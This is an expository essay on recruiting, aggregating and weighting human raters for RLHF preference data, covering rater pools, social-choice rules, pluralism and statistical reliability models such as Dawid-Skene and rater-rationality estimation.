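Anthropic tried a looser approach at about the same time as InstructGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited raters through Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They checked samples of the raters' writing instead of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on the money as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

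These raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The difference between this figure and OpenAI's figures does not measure the effect of selecting raters, because the tasks differed, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample of 320 comparisons was unrepresentative. Despite this low agreement, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as would be expected if much of the disagreement was noise that averaged out.

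Some errors did not average out. Raters often preferred answers with broken web links, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. On a separate set of test questions, the reward model was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer gave the wrong number of electors in a US presidential election. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on answers written by models, so unfamiliar text may have contributed to the error. The broken links are a clearer example of a problem a small team could fix, because a supervisor can tell 40 people to click every link and then check that they do.

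Anthropic's crowd was also small in practice, with roughly 20 people having produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed their raters. Even if those 20 contributed equally and a vast number of others supplied the rest, the effective number of raters was at most 31, compared with 40 for InstructGPT if its raters contributed equally. The researchers then turned their open call into something close to a selected team by picking the workers whose conversations they found most sophisticated and varied, inviting them to a chat channel and continuing to work with them.

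### Specialists and their price

The raters in these projects were generalists. Ouyang and colleagues generally told theirs to skip items that required expertise they lacked, which left some of the hardest answers without a human judgment. This gap matters more as models improve. In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues from earlier studies that automated judges already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the highest-quality human labels can improve them further. If so, a careful rater without special knowledge may add nothing on a question about drug interactions, and the developer needs a pharmacist.

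Gehrmann also calls for feedback from people with different cultures and experiences, because many qualities of a text have no objective measure. The argument for specialists is strongest when an answer can be wrong and much weaker when people want different things. A pharmacist, for example, can catch a dangerous dose but has no special authority on how bluntly to tell a patient about it.

Specialists are also hard to find and, as Freedman objected in 2022, expensive. The same money could instead pay for several ordinary raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. For that task, a specialist who costs three times as much as an ordinary rater would be the better purchase only if they agreed with the researchers more than 77% of the time.

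Three raters with independent errors would have reached 81%. The shortfall may come from mistakes the raters shared, although the researchers' own disagreements also cap the figure. On a technical subject, three laypeople can easily share a misconception, and then the specialist is worth the higher price.

Because specialists charge more, a fixed budget also buys fewer labels. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the dataset grew by the same factor. A developer who pays ten times as much per label on a fixed budget therefore gives up the accuracy that a tenfold larger dataset would have added. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, despite the gain from collecting three, because they wanted more comparisons. A developer can limit the cost by sending specialists only the items that need their expertise.

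### One rater in forty

A small pool also gives each person more influence. If 40 raters do equal shares of the work, each supplies 2.5% of the labels. Suppose one rater always chooses answer A, out of carelessness or malice, while the other 39 choose answer B 60% of the time. The pooled preference for B falls from 60% to 58.5%, so B still wins. In a pool of 3,000, the same person would lower it by 0.02 percentage points.

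The danger is greater on rare subjects. InstructGPT's data was about 96% English, with the rest spread over at least 20 other languages. If only one rater reads Slovak, that person sets the standard for every Slovak answer. Even a large pool of specialists has this problem. If a thousand specialists are spread evenly over 100 fields, each field has ten, and each specialist supplies a tenth of the labels in their field.

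Small pools are also more exposed to bad luck in hiring. If 5% of available raters are careless and a developer hires 40 at random, there is a 14% chance that at least four are careless, and those raters would produce a tenth or more of the labels. With 3,000 random hires, the share of careless raters will almost certainly be close to 5%. Screening is meant to lower the 5% itself, and a small team makes screening practical. A rater who clicks at random agrees with the researchers about half the time instead of 73%, and 100 checks are enough to detect the difference.

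A dishonest rater is harder to catch. Someone who answers carefully on 98% of items and deliberately wrongly on one political topic lowers their agreement rate by at most two percentage points, well within the margin of error of a 100-item check. Giving several people the same items on that topic would expose the pattern, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons were rated by only one person each to save money.

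## The case for many and varied raters

A developer that screens and supervises a few dozen raters can remove the errors it already recognises, but an error that nobody on the team notices, including the people who wrote the screening test, goes into the model. Some advocates of a large, mixed pool make an epistemic argument, based mainly on these unnoticed errors. Others make a political argument that the people who have to live with a system have a claim to shape it, even if a small team would make fewer mistakes. Advocates can favour different pools depending on which argument they accept.

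### What a narrow pool cannot notice

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the epistemic argument on social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. They start by observing that knowledge is spread across people. For example, a company reviewing its own weaknesses learns more by asking staff at every level than by asking only the top managers.

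They add that people often see a questionable assumption only when they compare it with another view. They write that during the Covid pandemic, social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped expose problems in the modelling and an excessive focus on health. What people notice also depends on their position in society. Primatologists stressed the role of males in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field and pointed out what the females were doing.

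Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to fix the heating. Answer A is to report the landlord to the authorities today. Answer B is to check first whether the law protects tenants from being evicted for complaining. Raters who have always had secure housing may prefer A because it is direct, while a rater who once lost a home after complaining sees at once that A could get the tenant evicted.

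Raters with secure housing share a bias that leads them to miss that danger, so hiring 4,000 of them instead of 40 would not help. The researchers who check the labels may miss it too. The epistemic argument therefore supports having varied raters more than having many.

Raters who notice the danger can still be too few to change the result. Suppose 95% of raters miss it and choose A 70% of the time, while the other 5% see it and always choose B. The pooled preference for A falls only from 70% to 66.5%, and its lead in the reward model shrinks from 0.85 points to 0.69, so training still favors A.

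González Barman and colleagues want raters to influence one another. They borrow the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea of "interactive objectivity", in which people can trust a result because a varied group has discussed it openly. They suggest letting raters write comments or new answers, and having raters who disagree discuss and revise their ratings over several rounds. This takes time and money, and it is easier with 40 people than with 4,000. The epistemic argument may therefore support a fairly small pool of very different people who talk to each other.

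Variety can also help when raters don't discuss their answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, expect broader input to make feedback on questions of truth more accurate, and they cite research on voting about facts. The limits of the jury theorem still apply, but people with different backgrounds may make less correlated errors, in which case each added rater improves accuracy more.

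### Who is entitled to decide

The political argument for varied raters rests on disagreement about values, not on what raters notice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into AI would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could amount to domination. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles rather than to find the correct morality and program it in.

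In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a similar standard to the goals AI companies set, such as the common goal that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that this goal gives too little guidance across the many settings in which people use AI, and that it leaves out the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They would align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

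An experiment could undermine the epistemic argument by showing that a narrow pool of raters spots as many harms as a varied one. That result would not settle the political argument, because someone can have a right to a vote without being an especially good judge. The two arguments also have different implications for how many people to recruit from each group. If people at the margins of society see harms that others miss, the epistemic argument supports hiring more of them than their share of the population, while the principle of one person, one vote supports hiring them in proportion.

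Gabriel's argument doesn't directly support using a large pool of raters. He considers three fair ways of choosing principles. One looks for values that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. Another asks what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, which a philosopher could try to work out alone. Only the third, adding up people's views or holding a vote, needs many people to take part. He values voting partly because it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, but he thinks less powerful AI may not need this kind of legitimacy. His argument is also about choosing principles, which raters aren't doing when they compare two answers about a career change.

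Conitzer and colleagues apply the argument more directly to ratings. Their co-author Rachel Freedman objected to a restricted pool in 2022 on grounds of cost, but here the group argues from fairness and public acceptance as well as accuracy. They start with the stakeholders, everyone the system will affect. If a developer cannot ask all the stakeholders, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative subset, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust.

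### Whether different people give different ratings

Both arguments would be much weaker if everyone rated alike. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called *DICES* to compare how different groups of raters judge the same conversations. In one part, 173 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. In another, 123 Americans judged 350. Dozens of people rated each conversation, and the dataset records their backgrounds. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite it as an example of careful recruitment.

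Even this pool is small for fine comparisons. Dividing 173 people by two countries, two genders and three age bands leaves about 14 in each group, so one or two unusual raters can create what looks like a group difference. The large number of ratings does not help much, because each group's ratings still come from about 14 people.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers far more people. More than 4,000 participants in 21 countries judged whether sentences from a set of about 4,500 were offensive. The researchers also measured how much each participant cared about six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity. Judgments varied substantially between regions, and participants' moral values helped explain the variation. This is good evidence that recruiting raters in only one region changes the labels. It is weaker evidence about chatbot training, because people who disagree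 about whether a sentence is offensive may still agree on which of two answers is more useful.

A different pool of raters might also change the opinions the finished model expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues tested nine language models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They used OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys, to compare the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models tuned with human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The models poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 and over.

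This roughly fits OpenAI's survey of the InstructGPT raters, in which most were graduates and none was 65 or older. But the raters may not be the cause, because OpenAI's instructions and example answers also shaped its tuned models, and older people write less of the internet text that models are first trained on. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the pool of raters.

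The models in that study are now several generations old, and it has become harder to check whether newer models' opinions come from their raters. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders can still survey a current model's opinions, but they usually can't compare the results with its raters' backgrounds.

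Xu and colleagues propose that developers plan a rater pool like a survey, by defining the population, setting quotas for each group, and recruiting through several channels. If a group still supplies only 5% of the labels but makes up 20% of the population, the developer can correct for this by weighting its labels by 4 and all others by 0.84. This correction is possible only if the pool includes raters from that group.

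A company can also get a large pool cheaply by collecting ratings from its users. González Barman and colleagues note that by January 2024, people in 193 countries could rate ChatGPT's answers. But they expect these users to be younger and better educated than the public, and those who click a rating button may differ from other users. Adding millions more of them would still leave out people who never use the product.

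### The rule that combines the ratings

A representative pool does not settle what the model learns, because different ways of combining the same judgments can give different results. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 people who rank three options. Think of the options as answers A, B and C:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
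| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.

A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. Here the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest victory, A over B, which leaves B in first place. Each answer therefore wins under one of the three rules, even though the raters' rankings are the same each time.

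Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which is sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Suppose six of ten raters prefer A to B, so A wins. Then add B2, a slightly worse copy of B. The six rank A, B, B2 and the other four rank B, B2, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B now beats A by 14 points to 12. A chatbot often produces two versions of the same answer, so the mix of answers the developer happens to sample can override a majority of raters.

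People who know that their ratings matter may also exaggerate. If three raters would honestly score an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the average is 5, but the first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median removes the incentive in this example, since it stays at 6 either way. A single rater in a pool of 3,000 has almost no influence on the average. An organised group of 300 could have a lot, and people have a reason to form such groups when the public has a real say.

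### Three kinds of pluralism

Advocates of varied pools often want a "pluralistic" model, but they can mean quite different things by this. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three meanings. Suppose 70% of a population thinks it is acceptable to move an ageing parent into a care home against the parent's wishes, and 30% thinks it is wrong.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, so it would set out both views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A developer could survey people to collect answers and then poll others to see which have enough support. The survey needs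 to cover all the reasonable answers, so a larger pool helps until they have all turned up.

A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular point of view on request. If a user asks how a Confucian or a libertarian would see the care home, the model should answer faithfully from that outlook. If the developer wants to train this ability from ratings, the number of raters who hold each outlook matters more than the total. A pool of 3,000 raters that is 2% Buddhist contains only 60 Buddhists. The developer also has to record each rater's outlook, because otherwise the model cannot learn which judgments go with which outlook.

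A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. Over many conversations, it would call the decision acceptable 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time. Adding raters helps most directly here, because it makes the estimates of these shares more precise. The standard error of the 30% estimate is about 7 percentage points with 40 randomly chosen raters and less than 1 point with 3,000.

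Ordinary RLHF can then lose that precision. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, ideal training reproduces the 70:30 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the majority's answer 99.98% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence, from their own and others' experiments, that standard alignment methods reduce this kind of pluralism.

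It is also unclear whether a chatbot should copy the population's distribution of views. Someone who asks for advice about a parent gains little from a model that picks a moral view at random, and such a model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues see copying the distribution as useful mainly for simulating populations and testing surveys. For advice, a range of reasonable answers seems more useful, although it can create a false balance if the developer chooses the range badly. The size of the rater pool matters most for copying the distribution, which is probably the least useful kind of pluralism for giving advice.

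### Prejudice, poor proxies and instructions

A varied pool of raters can bring in prejudice as well as insight. González Barman and colleagues accept that a truly pluralistic group may include sexist or racist views, which they do not want to guide the ratings. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit, since many countries already accept it, at least on paper, but someone still has to decide which ratings fall outside it. Gabriel raises the more general worry that people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making errors of the same kind. If so, even a perfectly representative sample of today's public would pass those errors on.

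This objection doesn't by itself favour a small pool, which also has prejudices and has fewer people who might challenge them. It weakens the political argument more than the epistemic one, because a developer who wants insight can consistently exclude hateful raters, while one who claims to let the public decide has to explain why part of the public doesn't count.

Recruiting for variety is also difficult in practice because developers can see a rater's country and age more easily than the rater's moral views, and the two may be only loosely connected. Suppose differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in some moral judgment. A random sample from one average country would then contain 90% of the variation, while a pool of engineering graduates from 20 countries might contain much less. González Barman and colleagues list gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality as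 natural dimensions of diversity, but leave open which of them matter most and note that cultural background and ways of thinking are harder to measure. One partial solution is to ask raters about their values directly, as in *D3CODE*. Later projects such as PRISM and Community Alignment have collected preferences from much broader groups than the early RLHF teams.

Varied raters may also lack expertise. González Barman and colleagues mention tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They ask whether feedback from a more mixed group of users might weaken a model on precise tasks. They have no evidence that ratings caused this fall, but the concern is reasonable because varied life experience does not help raters check whether a number is prime.

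Perhaps the most serious objection to using varied raters is that they all work from the developer's instructions. OpenAI decided which groups counted as protected and gave InstructGPT's raters examples of harmful text. One example, a sentence defending Stalin's actions against his enemies, was labelled "potentially harmful". If every rater follows such instructions faithfully, raters from 100 countries will produce much the same labels as raters from one.

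Rulebooks, however, leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) describes when this happens. If all the written principles favour the same answer, the rater has nothing to add. But a principle of being helpful may favour "Take an aspirin" while a principle of referring people to experts favours "See a doctor", and the rater then has to decide which matters more. The rater also has to decide when no principle favours either answer. Recent studies cited in Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) find that a substantial portion of preference data falls into these two categories.

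So raters do have some power, and it matters who they are. They use this power one comparison at a time, often without knowing that they are setting a priority between principles, and the developer can take it away by writing more detailed rules or choosing different pairs of answers. It gives some support to the epistemic argument, since a rater who has been evicted can still mark down the risky advice. It supports the political argument much less, because the public has not chosen these raters to act for it and cannot hold them to account.

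In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov reject both justifications where reasonable people disagree about morality. They argue that neither crowdsourcing nor RLHF gives a model's controversial moral outputs enough epistemic support or political legitimacy. They object to written constitutions for the same reason, so having the public help write rules instead of rating outputs would not automatically satisfy them. González Barman and colleagues nevertheless want a varied panel to write the raters' instructions and revise them when cases arise that they do not cover. Panel members could argue with the developer about whether the sentence on Stalin is harmful, whereas a rater can only apply the answer.

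## The case for weighting raters instead of removing them

An ordinary reward model gives a careless click as much weight as a considered judgment, whatever the size of the rater pool, because its formula has no term for who made the choice. Supporters of weighting want to keep the whole pool and add a term for each rater's reliability. The developer estimates that reliability and uses it to decide whom to ask and how much to trust each answer. Removing a rater is the same as setting that rater's weight to zero, which can discard useful information.

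### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Preference data has no correct answer for each item, so we can't measure a rater's reliability by comparing their labels with correct answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives this as a reason why older methods of checking annotators don't carry over to preference data.

Medical statisticians faced a similar problem, since patient records contain errors of observation and the true facts are often unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their procedure can start with a guess at those answers. It counts each observer's errors against the guess, uses the resulting error rates to work out which answers are probably true, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

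Suppose three raters judge the same ten comparisons. In the table, A stands for whichever answer the majority chose.

| Comparisons | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Chance that A is right after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | A | 98% |
| 3 | A | B | A | 90% |
| 3 | A | A | B | 90% |
| 1 | B | A | A | 38% |

The first step is to assume that the majority is always right. Under that assumption, rater 1 is right nine times out of ten and the other two are each right seven times out of ten. The second step is to recount the votes using these accuracies. If the two answers start out equally likely and the raters err independently, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by the rater's accuracy divided by the rater's error rate, which is 9 for rater 1 and about 2.33 for each of the others. In the last row, raters 2 and 3 together multiply the odds of A by about 5.4,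 while rater 1 multiplies the odds of B by 9. B is now the more likely answer, although two of the three raters chose A.

A second round lowers the estimated accuracy of raters 2 and 3 to 0.63 and raises the chance of B from 62% to 75%. With more rounds, the procedure ends up treating rater 1 as infallible. It gives no warning that ten comparisons are far too few to support that conclusion.

This example gives each rater a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene's model estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can also describe a rater who calls too many comparisons a tie. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this fuller version to chatbot answers. One of its datasets, MultiPref, has 227 raters and 10,461 comparisons. The average reliability score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most raters scored between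 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had labeled so few comparisons that their scores were unstable.

Huang and colleagues then trained models on the inferred labels and gave less weight to comparisons that reliable raters disagreed on. With DPO, this raised one Llama model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other tests showed gains.

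Some of those gains came from a second dataset that does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated the first label on every comparison as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. If these assumed raters mix labels from different people, some of the benefit may come from handling disputed comparisons more cautiously rather than from knowing which raters are reliable.

### What an inconsistent rater can teach

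Counting errors treats all mistakes alike, but people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, used a model that takes this into account. If A is better than B by an amount $\Delta$, a rater prefers A with probability

$$p = \sigma(\beta\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the rater's rationality, not the penalty weight it stood for earlier. A rater with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the ordinary one for fitting a reward model. When $\beta$ is large, the rater almost always picks the better answer. Rationality here only means choosing consistently in line with the values that the model assumes.

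Ignoring differences in $\beta$ can distort what the reward model learns. Suppose half the raters have $\beta = 1$ and the other half have $\beta = 10$, and the developer fits one ordinary reward model to all of them. A true gap of 0.5 between two answers comes out as 1.44, and a true gap of 2 comes out as 2.76. The second gap is four times the first but comes out less than twice as large.

Barnett and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that a less consistent rater is often more informative. If answer A is better than answer B, a perfectly consistent rater picks A every time, so their choices don't show whether A is slightly better or far better. A less consistent rater sometimes picks B, but does so less often as the gap widens, so how often they pick B shows how close the two answers are.

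Statisticians measure how much one answer reveals about $\Delta$ by its Fisher information, which here equals $\beta^2 p(1-p)$. The factor $\beta^2$ reflects how sharply the rater's choices respond to the gap, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the choice becomes predictable. The estimate's variance is roughly one divided by the total information, so we can work out how many answers a developer needs. For a gap of 0.5:

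| Rater's $\beta$ | Chance of picking the better answer | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | about 430 |
| 3 | 82% | 1.34 | about 75 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.66 | about 150 |

No rater is the most informative on every question, because the most informative $\beta$ depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. When the gap is 0.5, a developer who keeps only the raters with $\beta = 10$ needs about twice as many comparisons as one who uses raters with $\beta = 3$. A comparison gives the most information when the rater picks the better answer about 92% of the time. That takes a $\beta$ of about 4.8 for a gap of 0.5, 24 for a gap of 0.1, and 1.2 for a gap of 2.

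These figures are about the size of the gap between answers, which matters when a model has to trade one quality against another or when training depends on score differences, as it does in RLHF. A developer who only wants to know which answer is better should ask the most consistent rater available.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on 21 simulated raters, whose rationality $\beta$ was evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The raters compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered to vegans. For each of 100 questions, the algorithm chose the rater whose answer would, in expectation, improve its estimates most. Over 100 repetitions, this beat always asking the most rational rater, asking one at random, and always asking a rater with $\beta = 1$. The algorithm relied on highly rational raters at first, to learn which restaurants were better, and on less rational ones later,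 to learn by how much.

The simulated raters made exactly the kind of mistakes the formula describes, and the algorithm had each rater's $\beta$. A real rater swayed by a confident tone may choose the worse answer even when the gap is large, and those choices would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Deciding when to ask

Asking a rater costs money, and at some point further answers are not worth the price. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes this cost in a problem called the hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and learns from the payoffs it receives. In the hidden version, the agent can't see how large its payoffs are. At each step it can either choose an option or pay a teacher to compare two possible outcomes.

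The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Papers on applications are worth 8 points to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1, but the system isn't given these values. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and averages 6.6 points. The second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, and averages 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 points, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The student ranks the three types in the same order in both cases, so the system has to learn how large the gaps between them are.

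It can ask three professors, whose $\beta$ values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The third would give practically the same answers in both cases. The second professor's answers do contain some information about the size of the gap, but estimating it to within a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 of them. A little inconsistency is useful, but an almost random rater is nearly as uninformative about the gap as a perfect one.

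Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, active teacher selection, keeps a range of guesses about the hidden values and plans several steps ahead. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 steps each. It learned the values more accurately than the alternatives and earned the most reward on average, with early rewards counting more. When the researchers let it decide when to ask but chose the professor at random, it typically failed to find the best conference. When they increased the penalty for asking, it asked less often and took longer to find the best conference.

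The main alternatives collected answers only during a fixed opening period, which is roughly how developers usually gather preference data. However, these alternatives based their estimates on the middle professor, who would pick application papers over theory papers only 52% of the time, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage over a sensible fixed schedule.

In a second simulation, the options were vaccines and the "teachers" were Covid tests, ranging from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A policy that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it saved the cost of testing, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

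The developer also needs a way to estimate $\beta$. The developer can estimate only the product $\beta\Delta$ from a rater's choices on one comparison. If someone picks A 82% of the time, $\beta$ could be 3 with a gap of 0.5, or 1 with a gap of 1.5. Freedman and colleagues solve this by giving every rater the same comparison. The gap is then the same for all of them, so the logarithm of each rater's odds of picking A is proportional to that rater's $\beta$. If one rater picks A 62% of the time and another 82%, the logarithms are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second rater's $\beta$ is three times as large.

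In simulations with two teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell an almost random teacher from a good one, but much less useful for distinguishing teachers with similar values. The method also needs each teacher to answer the same comparison many times. People remember their earlier answers, so a developer would have to use many comparisons with similar gaps instead.

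### Reliability that depends on the subject

A rater may judge answers about cooking well and answers about contract law badly, and a single $\beta$ averages the two. CHAI's summary of Freedman's 2024 lecture calls the uneven knowledge of teachers the "expertise problem". *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate $\beta$ for each subject. Its algorithm chooses the comparison and the rater together to estimate all parts of the reward model as precisely as possible.

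They prove that even within a subject, the rater with the highest $\beta$ is not always the most informative. They conclude that lawyers should not be the only people to compare answers to legal questions. Their proof supports this only if other people make fewer mistakes as the gap in quality between the answers widens. Laypeople who share a misconception about the law can prefer the worse answer however large the gap is.

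Liu and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, which records who made each rating. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated the resulting 308 values of $\beta$ together with the reward model. To fix the scale, they set every group's $\beta$ to 1 on the first topic. This assumes that all 14 groups are equally consistent on that topic, and any real difference there would distort a group's other values.

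With a budget of 5,000 labels, they used each trained reward model to pick the best of several answers that people had already scored. They ran the test twice, with labels collected in batches of 50 and of 100:

| What the algorithm chose | Average human score, batches of 50 | Average human score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
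| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both gave the best result, but it beat random choice by only about one point in the first test and half a point in the second. Choosing raters alone helped slightly in one test and hurt slightly in the other. These gains are much smaller than a developer might expect from the simulations.

### When raters want different things

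Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers share one set of values and differ only in how well they apply them. Barnett and colleagues make the same assumption, though they note that people's tastes in restaurants vary. Dawid and Skene's method likewise assumes that each question has one true answer. When these assumptions fail, a reliability score can penalise people for their values.

The problem is clearest when the score depends on agreement. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid and Skene's approach as "a popularity contest for labels". Suppose ten raters want the same thing on 90% of comparisons, and on these each picks the right answer nine times out of ten. The other 10% concern moving an ageing parent into a care home, and there seven raters always choose one answer and three the other. If the majority answer counts as correct, the seven are right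 91% of the time and the three 81%. The method therefore gives the three less weight on every subject, even where they are just as careful as the others.

The method also gives odds of more than 100,000 to one that the majority is right about care homes. Because it treats each vote as independent evidence of a single truth, it turns a 7–3 split over values into near-certainty about a fact.

Estimating reliability separately for each subject would protect the three raters' scores on other topics but make the problem worse on care homes. Their estimated accuracy there would be zero, so Dawid and Skene's full model would count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer, as it would for a rater who had confused the two buttons.

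Similar disagreements occur in real safety ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that treating such disagreement as noise silences minority views. Both papers criticise majority voting, but weighting raters by agreement can push the result further towards the majority than voting does.

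Huang and colleagues say that their inferred "true preference" is a statistical summary and does not imply that one answer is objectively correct. But their method classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally, and they removed ties before training. In some of those comparisons, the two answers may have been about equally good. In others, people may have held firm and opposing views, and the model would learn neither view from them.

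Scores can also be unfair even when no moral question is involved. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of $\beta$ may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so that the system rarely sends questions to some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on how the system distributes questions.

An error that everyone shares causes the opposite problem, because it lowers nobody's score. In the earlier example of the honest and flattering answers, every rater sees the flattering one as 0.2 points better. A rater with $\beta = 10$ chooses it 88% of the time, and one with $\beta = 1$ only 55%. An agreement-based method will give the first rater more weight, although that rater makes the mistake more often.

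### Relaxing the assumptions

A developer can relax most of these assumptions by collecting more data:

| Assumption | How to relax it | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows each rater's $\beta$ | Estimate $\beta$ together with the reward model | Comparisons that several raters answer |
| $\beta$ is the same on every subject | Estimate it separately by subject | Many labels from each rater, or group of raters, on each subject |
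| All raters share the same values | Fit separate scores for different raters or groups | Several raters per comparison, and questions put twice to the same rater |
| Raters share no bias | Measure the bias directly | Comparisons with independently verified answers |

The number of checked labels needed for the second row grows quickly. At about 100 for each estimate, 22 topics would take 2,200 labels per rater, or 88,000 for a team of 40. Grouping raters, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces that number, but a careful person in a careless group then gets the group's low weight. Individual weighting is therefore most practical in a pool small enough for each rater to do a lot of work.

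A developer can separate carelessness from dissent by asking the same rater the same question again after some time. If the gap is 0.5, a rater with $\beta = 1$ gives the same answer twice only 53% of the time, while one with $\beta = 10$ does so 99% of the time. A member of a moral minority can disagree with nearly everyone and still answer consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also treats a rater's inconsistency as a sign that the recorded preferences may not be valid.

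If a rater who disagrees with the others gives the same answers when questions are repeated, the developer can predict that rater's answers separately instead of giving them a low weight. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) used a similar approach, in which a single model predicts each annotator's labels separately. But consistent answers can reflect either a firm moral view or a firm misconception, and repeating the questions won't show which.

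Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the pool. On factual questions, the developer can include comparisons in which one answer is verifiably wrong but agrees with the user, and count how often raters prefer it. This directly measures the bias toward agreement, even if every rater has it. The method doesn't work for questions without a verified answer, such as how to care for an ageing parent.

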